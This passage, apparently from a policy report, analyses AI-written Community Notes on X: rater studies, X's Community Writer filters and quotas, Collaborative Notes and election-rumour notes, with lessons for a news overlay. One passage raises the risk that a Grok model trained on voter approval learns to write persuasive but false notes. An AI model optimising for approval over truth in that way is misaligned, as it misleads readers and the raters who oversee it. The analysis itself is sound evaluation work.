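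That would be a bigger problem on newspaper articles, where the note criticises a reporter who may have read the same documents. An overlay could have a second model compare each note with its sources before anyone votes, and reject the note if they don't match. Voters could then concentrate on whether the note is fair and worth showing, which a source check can't decide.

A proposed note can do harm even if readers never approve it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The note never passed the vote, and only some users could see it. But screenshots of it spread, Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a since-deleted post, and people accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. An overlay would also have to show unapproved notes to its volunteers, any of whom could share screenshots.

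## How voters on X rated notes written by language models

From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, ran their own AI note writer on X, and the site's volunteers rated its notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares the 1,614 AI notes, on 1,597 posts, with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Earlier tests of AI notes relied on benchmarks or recruited judges, who may give the answers they think a researcher wants. These ratings came from contributors who were already using X. X labels AI notes, so the raters could tell which ones a machine had written, and this may have affected how some of them voted.

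### How the writer worked

X sent AI writers only posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. Li and Bakker's program handled each post in five steps:

1. It gathered the post's text, date and images, along with any post it quoted or replied to.
2. Grok-4-fast, a model with access to X, searched the web and X for evidence. It also looked up the author and read the replies, to find out whether people were taking the post as a joke. The prompt asked for sources from the left, the centre and the right.
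3. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether the post needed a note and whether the evidence was strong enough to support one. Its instructions were to ignore trivial errors and, when unsure, to write nothing.
4. The same model wrote a note of under 280 characters, using only the evidence from step 2 and citing at least one link.
5. Software checked that the links worked and that the note wasn't too long. A classifier supplied by X then checked the tone, mainly to catch notes that expressed an opinion.

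The model turned down 35.9% of the posts: 29.0% because they didn't seem to need a note, and 6.9% for lack of evidence.

Volunteers' notes on the same posts give a rough check on these decisions. Of the posts that the model classified as needing no note, 7.8% got a human note with helpful status. Of the posts it wrote on, at most 15% did (240 such notes on 1,597 posts). So the model was somewhat able to identify posts that needed a note, but not very accurately. Of the posts it dropped for lack of evidence, 12.2% got a helpful human note, and the model's tools may have been the problem. Volunteers wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in this group and on 73% of the posts about AI-generated content, where a reverse image search would have helped.

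### Late notes get fewer votes

Of the notes written by volunteers, 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. Voters also rejected a larger share of the volunteers' notes (4.1%, compared with 1.1%). Most notes of both kinds never got a result.

The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they came late. The program had to wait until users flagged a post, whereas a volunteer could write a note immediately. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

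X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few votes, and the difference between 22 and 51 votes can decide whether a note is shown. If voters like two notes equally, with an average residual of 0.5, the one with 51 votes scores 0.43 and passes the threshold of 0.40, while the one with 22 votes scores 0.36 and stays hidden.

Among notes with at least 30 ratings, AI and human notes reached helpful status at about the same rate (27.9% and 27.0%). The rates were also close for notes written within an hour of each other on the same post (21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human ones), although only 190 AI notes qualified for that comparison. Timing therefore seems to explain why AI notes reached that status less often overall, but correcting for it does not put them ahead of human notes. In the one-hour comparison, AI notes were still rejected less often (2.1% against 6.0%).

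An overlay that checked articles on publication would avoid this delay, but it would lack the flags that Li and Bakker's program used to find what to check.

### Left, centre and right

Individual votes are a better guide than published notes, because a vote doesn't depend on how many other people vote. Li and Bakker sorted raters by the viewpoint number X's software gives them. In this data, negative numbers correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. The table shows the average share of each note's votes.

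| Raters | "Helpful": AI notes | "Helpful": human notes | "Not helpful": AI notes | "Not helpful": human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but simple averages like these can mislead if generous raters happened to see more of one kind. The researchers therefore fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between notes. With votes scored from 0 to 1 as before, its estimate of the AI advantage for a rater with viewpoint *f* is:

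> AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

For someone exactly in the centre, *f* is zero and the advantage is 0.104, or about 10 percentage points. The last term shrinks the advantage towards both extremes, and the middle term makes it shrink faster on the right. The advantage is still 10 points at −0.5 but only about 1 point at +0.5. It reaches zero at roughly −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right, and beyond those points the model predicts that people prefer human notes. These crossing points are approximate because they depend on the shape of curve the researchers chose.

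The study doesn't establish why the right was less impressed, but the choice of sources may be part of the reason. Li and Bakker's program cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, while volunteers cited them in 1.6% and 1.1%. Volunteers linked far more often to posts on X (18.7% against 4.2%). Many American conservatives distrust large news organisations, and asking the model for sources from across the spectrum may not have been enough to satisfy them. Weaker support on the right makes a note less likely to be approved, because the bridging rule requires support from raters with differing views.

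The advantage also varied by subject. It was largest for health (17 points) and for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (15 points), where good sources are easy to find. It was 11 points for politics, 7 for international conflicts and 3 for AI-generated content, which is within the margin of error. Notes on text-only posts did somewhat better than notes on posts with video, which is mildly encouraging for notes on news articles.

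### When the same people rated both notes

Part of the 10-point advantage may come from comparing notes on different posts, since nearly half of the AI notes were on posts where no volunteer had written one. In a version of the statistical model that allows for differences between posts instead of between notes, the advantage falls to 6.6 points.

Li and Bakker also ran a stricter test, using only votes from people who had rated every note on a post. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. They put these votes through X's scoring software and got an average helpfulness of 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones. After they adjusted for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small beside the 0.40 that a note needs to pass. With only about eight ratings per note, just 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human ones passed, a difference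 that could easily be chance.

People who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same vote 71.0% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note higher in 13.2%. Many ties are to be expected when most votes are "helpful". Some raters had probably read one note before the other, and a second note may seem less useful if it repeats the first one's correction.

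Voters found the AI notes at least as acceptable as the volunteers' notes, though any advantage was small in a fair comparison. That is good enough for an overlay on news articles, which has no established group of volunteers whose notes the AI would need to beat.

### True notes that nobody needed

The table compares the reasons raters ticked for AI and human notes on the same posts. A "helpful" vote counts as favourable, a "not helpful" vote as critical, and a "somewhat helpful" vote as both.

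| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of favourable votes** | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| **Share of critical votes** | | |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone, but critics were about as likely to call them "incorrect", and the small difference could be chance. Nobody in this study independently checked whether the notes were true.

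The program's main fault was writing notes that nobody needed. According to Li and Bakker, this often happened when it took a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally. It did so even though step 2 was partly meant to catch jokes and step 3 included an instruction to leave them alone.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US policy institute, gives examples from other AI writers. One note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another accurately stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. A program that only compares notes with their sources would have approved both notes, because their facts were right.

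Purnell's figures for satire and jokes seem to suggest the opposite, but they probably leave out notes that missed the joke. AI notes in this category reached helpful status 25.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for human notes. Purnell sorted notes into topics by looking for keywords in the note itself, and a note that misses the joke probably doesn't contain the word "satire". AI writers may therefore be very good at labelling satire when they recognise it and still write embarrassing notes when they don't.

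The developer of "Is this true?" also built one of the first AI note writers on X and found that it produced far too many mediocre or bad notes. Purnell reports that it improved after the developer added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

### Columns, satire and quotations

Newspapers often print sentences that aren't meant literally, such as a columnist's claim that the council "has declared war on motorists". A model that interprets this literally might add a note that the council has made no such declaration and spent £2 million on road repairs last year. The figure may be right, but the note is a reply to the columnist's argument, and readers who agree with the column will see it as heckling.

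The overlay should cover factual claims in opinion pieces. If a column says that parking fines have tripled since 2022, and council records show they rose 20%, readers should get a note. The model would have to separate claims about figures and events from the argument around them, sometimes within one sentence.

Whether a note on satire is useful depends largely on where people see the article. A note under a spoof about a tax on daylight, explaining that the government has no such plan, would make the overlay look ridiculous. The same note becomes useful if somebody posts the headline on social media without saying where it came from. Li and Bakker's program could check the replies for signs of laughter, but many newspaper pages have no comments. These pages usually carry labels such as "Opinion" or "Satire", which the extension could pass to the model.

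Quotations are harder, because the newspaper can be right while the speaker is wrong. Suppose an article reports the mayor's claim that crime has doubled, and police figures show a rise of 10%. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The article gives the police figure in the next paragraph.** No note is needed.
- **The article leaves the claim unanswered.** A note is worth having, but it should say that the mayor's figure is wrong, so that readers don't think the newspaper misquoted anyone.
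- **The article is a profile, and the mayor is obviously exaggerating for effect.** A note would probably annoy people, although a voter who takes the claim seriously might want one.

Raters on X complained that some notes were unnecessary, even though users had already flagged the posts. A newspaper overlay could collect similar flags from readers through a button for requesting a note.

### Twenty-four AI writers against everyone else

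Purnell's study is much larger, covering 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. R Street has a stake in the result. Purnell uses the success of Community Notes to argue against European-style rules on content moderation, for a federal law that would override some state laws on AI, and for keeping Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the counts, but the interpretation calls for more caution.

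Purnell found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, twice the 8.9% for human notes. The human notes differed from those in Li and Bakker's study, which found what looks like the opposite. Purnell counted everything that volunteers wrote, including many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, whereas AI writers get a selection of posts that users have already flagged. When volunteers wrote on the posts in Li and Bakker's test, 18.0% of their notes reached helpful status, the same rate as Purnell's AI writers. Much of the AI notes' lead probably comes from the choice of posts.

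Purnell's human group may include automated accounts, because Purnell classified writers as AI only if they had enrolled through X's official interface for AI writers. The Columbia Journalism Review found an automated account outside that interface, which Purnell's method would count as human, that had written over 50,000 notes in a year warning people about deceptive sites.

Purnell prefers a measure that counts only notes that voters accepted or rejected. Of these, voters accepted 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's figures gives 92% and 81%, so in both studies voters seldom rejected an AI note outright. However, the measure leaves out the roughly three-quarters of notes that were still waiting for more ratings, and on a small overlay nearly every note would be waiting.

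The study also estimates how many of 7,040 AI notes with few ratings would reach helpful status if more people rated them. Purnell expects 6,193 (88%) to do so and calls this conservative, but it looks far too high. Only 29% of Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 50 ratings had reached helpful status. Purnell had already excluded notes that X was blocking for one-sided support, which explains some of the difference. But notes that few people rated are probably worse, on average, than notes that got a clear result.

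A more useful figure for planning an overlay is the number of votes per published note. Purnell divided the total ratings for each kind of note by the number of notes that reached helpful status, and got 304 for AI notes and 908 for human ones. If an article with 100,000 readers brings in ten votes, as in the earlier example, collecting 304 votes would take about 30 such articles. The real requirement would be lower, though still high, because some of the votes on X came after the note was already public.

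The reasons voters gave match well across the two studies. In Purnell's data, 50.6% of "not helpful" votes on AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed, compared with 42.4% for human notes. These voters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (21.2% compared with 33.3%), and incorrect equally often (about 32% for both). The percentages are higher than Li and Bakker's partly because Purnell left out "somewhat helpful" votes, which are milder.

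### Outdated facts that voters stopped

CJR published its analysis in November 2025, when AI notes had been on X for only two months. It covered eight AI accounts, which wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. More than three-quarters of all notes from this period still had no rating. Among the rest, voters found AI notes helpful about as often as human-written ones.

Some notes were wrong about who was president. One bot wrote that an incident involving ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had taken place in September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another called Trump a private citizen during his second term. The models probably relied on training data from before the 2024 election. Voters kept both notes from appearing, but an overlay like OpenErrata, which shows the model's findings without a vote, would have shown them to readers.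 Giving the model the date and a short list of current office-holders should prevent the most basic errors of this kind, but not errors about who runs a particular hospital or football club.

The bot that misdated the Boston protest video eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its own wrong note. That autumn it was also the most prolific writer of Community Notes on X. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, Mantzarlis (2025) counted 1,143 notes from it since September, 174 of which (15%) had reached helpful status. Two volunteers in the top ten were far more selective, with 53 helpful notes out of 102 and 53 out of 69. The bot led by writing more notes, which is a poor model for an overlay if every extra note uses up some of the raters' patience.

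The table sets the three comparisons side by side. The last row covers only notes that voters accepted or rejected.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell | CJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writers | Their own | 24 accounts | 8 accounts |
| Human notes | On the same posts | On any post | On any post |
| Notes with helpful status, AI and human | 13.1% and 18.0% | 18.0% and 8.9% | No figures |
| Accepted rather than rejected, AI and human | 92% and 81% | 89% and 69% | About equal |

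CJR's "about equal" assessment conflicts with Purnell's finding that AI notes led on this measure in every month, including the first two. CJR doesn't give the numbers behind its comparison. By the end of October, AI accounts had written only 1,749 notes, and most of those had no result, so a modest difference would have been hard to see.

Both CJR and Purnell found large differences between individual AI writers. In Purnell's data, the seven busiest each had more than 86% of their decided notes accepted, while two less active ones had only 32% and 46% accepted, well below the human average. An operator can't assume that a new AI writer will do as well as Li and Bakker's, so it would have to test the writer on its own readers first.

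These results also come from a time when AI wrote a minority of notes. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Voters who tolerated an occasional unnecessary note may be less forgiving when AI writes half the notes they see.

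## X's own AI note writers and control over the supply of notes

X itself runs the accounts that write most of the AI notes on its site, using a program called the Community Writer, which the company's engineers described in September 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, measured its work over four weeks in June. The program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, but its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as other writers did. A news overlay will be short of ratings, so its designers have good reason to study how X did this.

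### How the Community Writer saves votes

The program works on posts that users already doubt. People can press a button to request a note, or reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?". X sorts the posts into four feeds by how many people have done either. The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest gets about 24,400, and a single question to Grok can be enough to put a post there.

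The small feed has the highest share of posts that need a note, but half of its posts are at least ten hours old. In the largest feed the median age is three hours, and a tenth of the posts arrive within nine minutes. The largest feed also includes 73% of the posts on which volunteers wrote a helpful note, compared with 24% for the smallest. The Community Writer reads all four and relies on a series of filters:

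1. A model predicts whether a post will get a visible note, using its text, its author's history and how quickly people are sharing it. It drops obscure posts, because a note there would never collect the ten or so ratings it needs. This saves raters from voting on notes that can't pass.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post. One is the standard model, and X trained the other on past notes and votes. Each writes up to three drafts, or declines if the post isn't misleading or the evidence is too thin. A classifier picks the best draft from each, so raters see one or two notes at most, not six.
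3. Three more models try to reject what is left. One predicts whether voters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, so that volunteers don't have to vote down the same mistake again. The third looks at screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If the note says that a photo comes from an earlier event, the same photo must appear in the source.
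4. If a proposed note hasn't reached helpful status after one hour, the program researches the post again, and it does the same after three hours. It proposes a new version only if the changes are substantial, which spares raters from judging nearly the same note twice.
5. A last model checks the votes every minute and deletes notes that will probably fail. It usually waits for five votes, but it can act after three if the signs are bad enough.

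The table follows the posts in the largest feed through these filters during the four weeks.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Arrived in the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the first model | 116,649 |
| Grok wrote a draft | 76,787 |
| The program proposed a note | 8,981 |
| A note reached helpful status | 946 |

The first model reduces the work most. It discards 83% of the posts in this feed but keeps about three-quarters of those that had a helpful note from volunteers. Without the later filters, raters would have faced more than eight times as many notes.

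### What the June figures leave open

Miller and colleagues also found that 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for X's "top writers", the most successful 3.5% of active human contributors. The Community Writer's notes also drew 55% of all views of helpful notes, partly because it works quickly. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted.

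The evaluation measures approval and doesn't test whether the notes are true. That matters more than it did for earlier AI writers, because X trained one of the two Grok models on what voters had liked, which may have taught it to write the persuasive but false notes that Li, De and colleagues warned about. Checking a few hundred of that model's notes rated helpful against their sources would show whether this has happened.

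The program may also delete a correct note because the first few raters dislike it, before anybody else votes. The model receives the votes in three groups by viewpoint, which should help it recognise one-sided opposition. On a newspaper's site, nearly all the first raters may be loyal readers of that paper, so an overlay would do better to wait for votes from both sides before deleting a note.

### Entry tests for outside writers

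To run an AI note writer, an outsider needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. Volunteers don't see a new writer's notes until it passes three automatic tests on its latest 50 submissions:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- Another classifier scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that reached helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

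None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A writer could probably pass with 50 false notes, as long as each was politely worded and linked to a working page. The tests have also kept out few accounts. By June, 65 accounts had started the process, including some of X's own. Only five failed the last test, while 13 never sent in 50 notes and 15 passed but never published anything. Of the 32 that published, 19 were still active.

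Some outsiders set themselves stricter rules. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, runs an AI writer that covers only American politics. Mahadevan explains in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* that a cheap model first discards posts on other subjects. The program then searches for fact-checks and official records, and a more expensive model writes a note only if the evidence addresses the exact claim. Most of the time it writes no note. An earlier version made up links, so the program now discards any note in which the model has typed a web address itself, and adds links only from its search results.

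### Hit rates and daily quotas

Once a writer is in, its daily quota depends mainly on its hit rate:

> hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + needs more ratings)

The main hit rate calculation covers 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for working on posts few people see. Suppose a writer proposes 100 notes. Voters accept 20 and reject 5, another 45 have at least ten ratings but no result, and 30 are undecided with fewer than ten. The hit rate is the number accepted minus the number rejected, divided by the 70 notes that count, which gives 15 out of 70, or 21%. Deleted notes still count in the total, so a writer can't improve its record by proposing hundreds of notes and withdrawing the failures.

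The quota rises steeply. The last column below shows how many more helpful notes than rejected ones the writer would produce each day if it used its whole quota and every note got enough ratings to count.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus rejected, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can therefore produce 20 times as much. Human volunteers have no such quota, and most would do badly under it. Voters accept 10.4% of the volunteers' notes that have enough ratings to count and reject 9.0%, which gives a hit rate (acceptances minus rejections) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could propose only five notes a day.

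X also limits how many notes each AI writer can propose. A new writer may propose ten a day, and no writer may propose more than about five times its recent daily average. If voters reject three of a writer's last five decided notes, its quota drops to five a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two a day.

Writers with a good record also get access to more posts. All writers start with the smallest feed. To use the next two, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and a rejection rate of no more than 10%. For the largest feed and live voting figures, a writer's helpful notes must also outnumber its rejected ones by 100 over the last 90 days.

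### Which rules would work on news articles

An overlay open to many AI writers could use an entry test from its first day, because the test needs no voters. The test should add the missing check on facts. Each new writer could review 50 articles that experts have already examined, including some with no errors, and the operator would compare its notes with the experts' findings. The overlay could also easily adopt the rule on deleted notes and the cuts after a run of rejections.

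The hit rate would not work well if a typical note on a news article gets ten votes or fewer, because almost every note would be undecided and X's formula would leave most of those out. Instead, the operator could have people grade a random sample of 50 notes from each writer every month. If 80% of the sample were right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a bad writer but too large to rank the good ones.

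Rewarding approval also pushes writers towards easy subjects. Mahadevan expects a low helpfulness rating because political misinformation is a hard subject to cover. Under X's quotas, a writer who avoids politics can publish far more. A newspaper overlay needs notes on politics, so it should compare each writer with others who cover the same subject.

Limits should apply to each operator as well as to each account. The Community Writer proposed notes about 40,000 times over four weeks in June, or roughly 1,430 times a day, nearly three times the maximum for one account. It could exceed that maximum because X runs several accounts, as other developers may too. X's developer documentation also lists a cap of 250 requests a day for submitting notes, which gives large operators another reason to spread their work across accounts.

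### Six accounts run by X

The share of helpful notes written by AI has grown quickly. It averaged 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* announced a public tracker when the share was 22.9%, and predicted that it would reach 50% by December 2026. The tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, showed a peak of nearly 59% on 5 May and 53.6% by mid-May.

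At that point Indicator said the power to write notes was passing to a small group of "hobbyists and researchers". The Community Writer's paper and code showed that most of the notes came from X. DiResta (2026), writing with Alexios Mantzarlis for Indicator in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd*, counted the notes from September and found that six accounts using the Community Writer had written more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all helpful notes, including those written by people.

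DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has taken back much of the power it gave away. Community Notes was supposed to stop the company from deciding what counts as misinformation. Now X's own program chooses most of the posts that get a visible note and drafts those notes.

X's engineers had set out their defence in the paper two weeks earlier. The Community Writer runs outside the company's internal systems and gets its posts through the same public interface as everyone else. It must meet the same entry tests and quotas, and its notes go through the same vote. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported that X's slogan when it opened the interface in July 2025 was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." X has also released the program's code and prompts, so outsiders can examine how it chooses posts and rejects drafts.

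The public interface applies the same rules to X and to outsiders, but their costs differ. In June the Community Writer produced drafts for about 240,000 posts and revisions, of which some 3,600 led to a helpful note, or about one for every 66 drafts. If a draft costs 10 cents, the top of Forethought's rough estimate for checking a tweet, the month's drafts would cost an outsider about $24,000, or $6.60 per helpful note. The real figure could well be higher, since the program often writes several versions and runs two of the rejection models five times each. Mahadevan's site asks readers for donations to pay for a much smaller operation.

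X also has an advantage in data. The evidence against one post is often in another post, and Grok can search everything public on X. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that an outsider has to pay for that access. X's terms also forbid developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model, yet X trained its custom Grok on Community Notes data. So the engineers' claim that their program faces the same constraints as any other AI writer holds for how it receives posts and submits notes, but not for how X built it.

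X's defence is stronger on speed. When X's Community Writer and another AI writer both noted a post, X's was first 95% of the time. The other writers wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smaller feeds, where the typical post is about ten hours old, but they can earn access to the faster feeds. A writer with a 10% hit rate that used its full quota could reach the required 100 hits in 20 days. At 5%, it would have only about 68 hits after 90 days and would never qualify. A competent outsider could therefore catch up on speed if it could afford to read 24,000 posts a day.

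X's program leads mostly because it writes more notes and writes them sooner. Better notes don't seem to explain its lead. DiResta and Mantzarlis found that about 9% of its notes reach helpful status, which is in line with the other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues report a higher success rate for X's program than for other AI writers after leaving out notes with too few votes, but the difference is only just statistically significant.

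Volunteers still decide which notes appear, which limits X's control. But they can vote only on proposed notes, and X's models discard most drafts before volunteers see them. People can still write the missing notes themselves. Of the posts with a helpful note, 30% had no AI proposal.

It is less certain that volunteers will keep doing so. Another 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, which Miller and colleagues interpret as people being satisfied with the AI's version. They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and say that the daily number of helpful notes has risen 86% since AI writers arrived. Combined with the September count, however, that figure suggests that the number of helpful notes written by humans has fallen by at least 16%. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there are now 186. X's accounts write 55% of these, and everybody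 else writes about 84.

This calculation is rough because the two counts cover slightly different weeks, and volunteers may have had other reasons to write less. Purnell found the number of human notes fairly stable up to March 2026. Even so, an overlay that relies on people for the notes its AI can't write should track whether they stop contributing when the AI writes notes before they do.

X has clearly regained control over most of the supply of notes, though not over their approval. The hardest part to defend is how long this was unclear to outsiders. Raters could see that a machine had written a note, but not that the machine belonged to X. An overlay's operator will probably have to write most of the early notes too, since nobody else will have a reason to. It should put its name on those notes and publish the share of all notes that it writes.

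### Collaborative Notes

Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026, let people influence a note's wording as well as vote on it. When an experienced note writer requests a note, Grok drafts one. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. At launch, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026), the feature covered only posts in English, and only people with some record of helpful notes could make suggestions. X tells them whether Grok used their suggestion and why. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reported that Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, said outside AI writers might get the same feature if it worked well.

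Collaborative notes have worked poorly so far. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined every collaborative note up to 5 May, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. If the 1.8% is a share of versions, as it appears to be, at most about 3.3% of the posts received a helpful collaborative note.

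The suggestions were often useful. The researchers had GPT-5.5 sort 10,458 of them by type, after testing it against two people's labels. About 40% challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Almost 5% objected to AI writing notes. Grok used 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording, but only about 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

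On average, the last version of a note scored better than the first. Among 285 revisions that used a suggestion, the helpfulness score rose about 0.085 more in those that acted on a challenge to a claim than in the others. A note needs a score of 0.40 to appear. Gains were smaller when the suggestions came from people with strongly partisan voting records.

Some of the improvement may be luck. A score based on a handful of votes is unreliable, so a draft with an unusually low first score will tend to score higher next time even if Grok changes very little. The lowest-scoring drafts did improve most. The raters also changed between versions, since only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. A fairer test would show the old and new versions to similar groups of raters at the same time.

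The main problem was again a lack of votes. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. X treats each version as a new note, so the votes start again from zero. It also penalizes notes with few votes, which makes it practically impossible for a note to pass with five. The people who took part were mostly veterans. They had cast 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252 for raters of other notes.

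Nobody had proposed an ordinary note on 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes, though few people may have seen those posts, or they may have been harder to check.

Suggestions could be more useful on news articles, where a reader may have attended the council meeting or own the book that the model can't access. In April 2021, someone could have pointed out that the note on the Tribune's vaccine headline needed the medical examiner's finding. But an overlay shouldn't discard votes each time a note improves. It could keep them when a revision only fixes a link or shortens a sentence, and ask for new ones when the claim changes. For larger changes, De and colleagues suggest using the votes of people who rated both versions to estimate how other raters' votes would have changed, and reminding earlier raters to come back.

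## Disputed political claims, slow votes and organised voting

For the 2026 US midterms, Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, built an AI note writer for X. It looks for posts about American elections on which users have requested a note, and searches for evidence. Several language models share the rest of the work, including choosing posts, drafting notes and checking each other's drafts. DiResta approves each note before volunteers see it, because the bot is new and "sometimes a bit janky".

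Even with a person checking every note, the bot often couldn't get the evidence it needed, and accurate notes on partisan subjects often failed to win votes from both sides.

### Evidence that a bot can't reach

Some election claims are easy to check. If a post gives the wrong closing time for polling places, an official website will have the right one. Rumours are harder because they usually concern something that has just happened, such as an incident caught on video in which an election worker seems to mishandle ballots. The bot has to work out what the post alleges and where and when the incident took place, then find an account from somebody who knows what happened.

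That person is often a local official, and state and local government websites frequently block automated programs. Social networks do the same, so the bot may be unable to read an explanation that an official has posted publicly on Facebook. It then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the information elsewhere. In the 2022 midterms, according to research that Laprevotte cites, the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

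In the first hours there may be no answer to find, because election officials are busy running the election. The bot can't assume that a rumour is false, because some turn out to be true. Searching the web can make errors more likely if most of what has been published repeats the rumour. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026).

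A news overlay could avoid some of these problems. A volunteer can open a county website that blocks the operator's server and paste the relevant lines into a draft. DiResta expects the same rumours at every election, about dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines, with only the place changed. So an operator could write background notes in advance, for example on how vote counts reach news sites. These wouldn't establish what happened in a particular county, but they could give readers a reason to wait before believing a rumour.

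### Sixty notes and no correction

In the Los Angeles mayoral election, the notes failed even though the evidence was easy to find. After the primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. One of these posts got 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the claim to the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot between the two updates.

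The fact-checking site PolitiFact published the counts for the top three candidates:

| Candidate | Before the update | New votes | After the update | Total in the screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Bass | 117,579 | 12,850 | 130,429 | 130,429 |
| Spencer Pratt | 86,323 | 21,870 | 108,193 | 86,323 |
| Nithya Raman | 61,949 | 9,521 | 71,470 | 71,470 |

Pratt had gained more votes than either rival. The chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who worked for Trump's Justice Department, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

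DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had a total of about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, including 13 written by AI, and eight defended it. One of X's collaborative notes confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown, and so wrongly reported that Pratt had received no additional votes. A later version was accurate.

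None of the 60 notes reached helpful status, although they had plenty of ratings. A dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, which separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all of them as deadlocked.

More votes of the same kind would not have helped. Return to the simplified example in which half the raters are like Ann (viewpoint +1), half are like Dan (−1), the overall mean is 0.5 and everyone is averagely generous. Suppose that all of Ann's side rate an accurate note helpful, and that a share *p* of Dan's side do the same while the rest vote "not helpful". With *k* votes in total, the note scores roughly:

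> helpfulness = (p / 2) × k / (k + 8.97)

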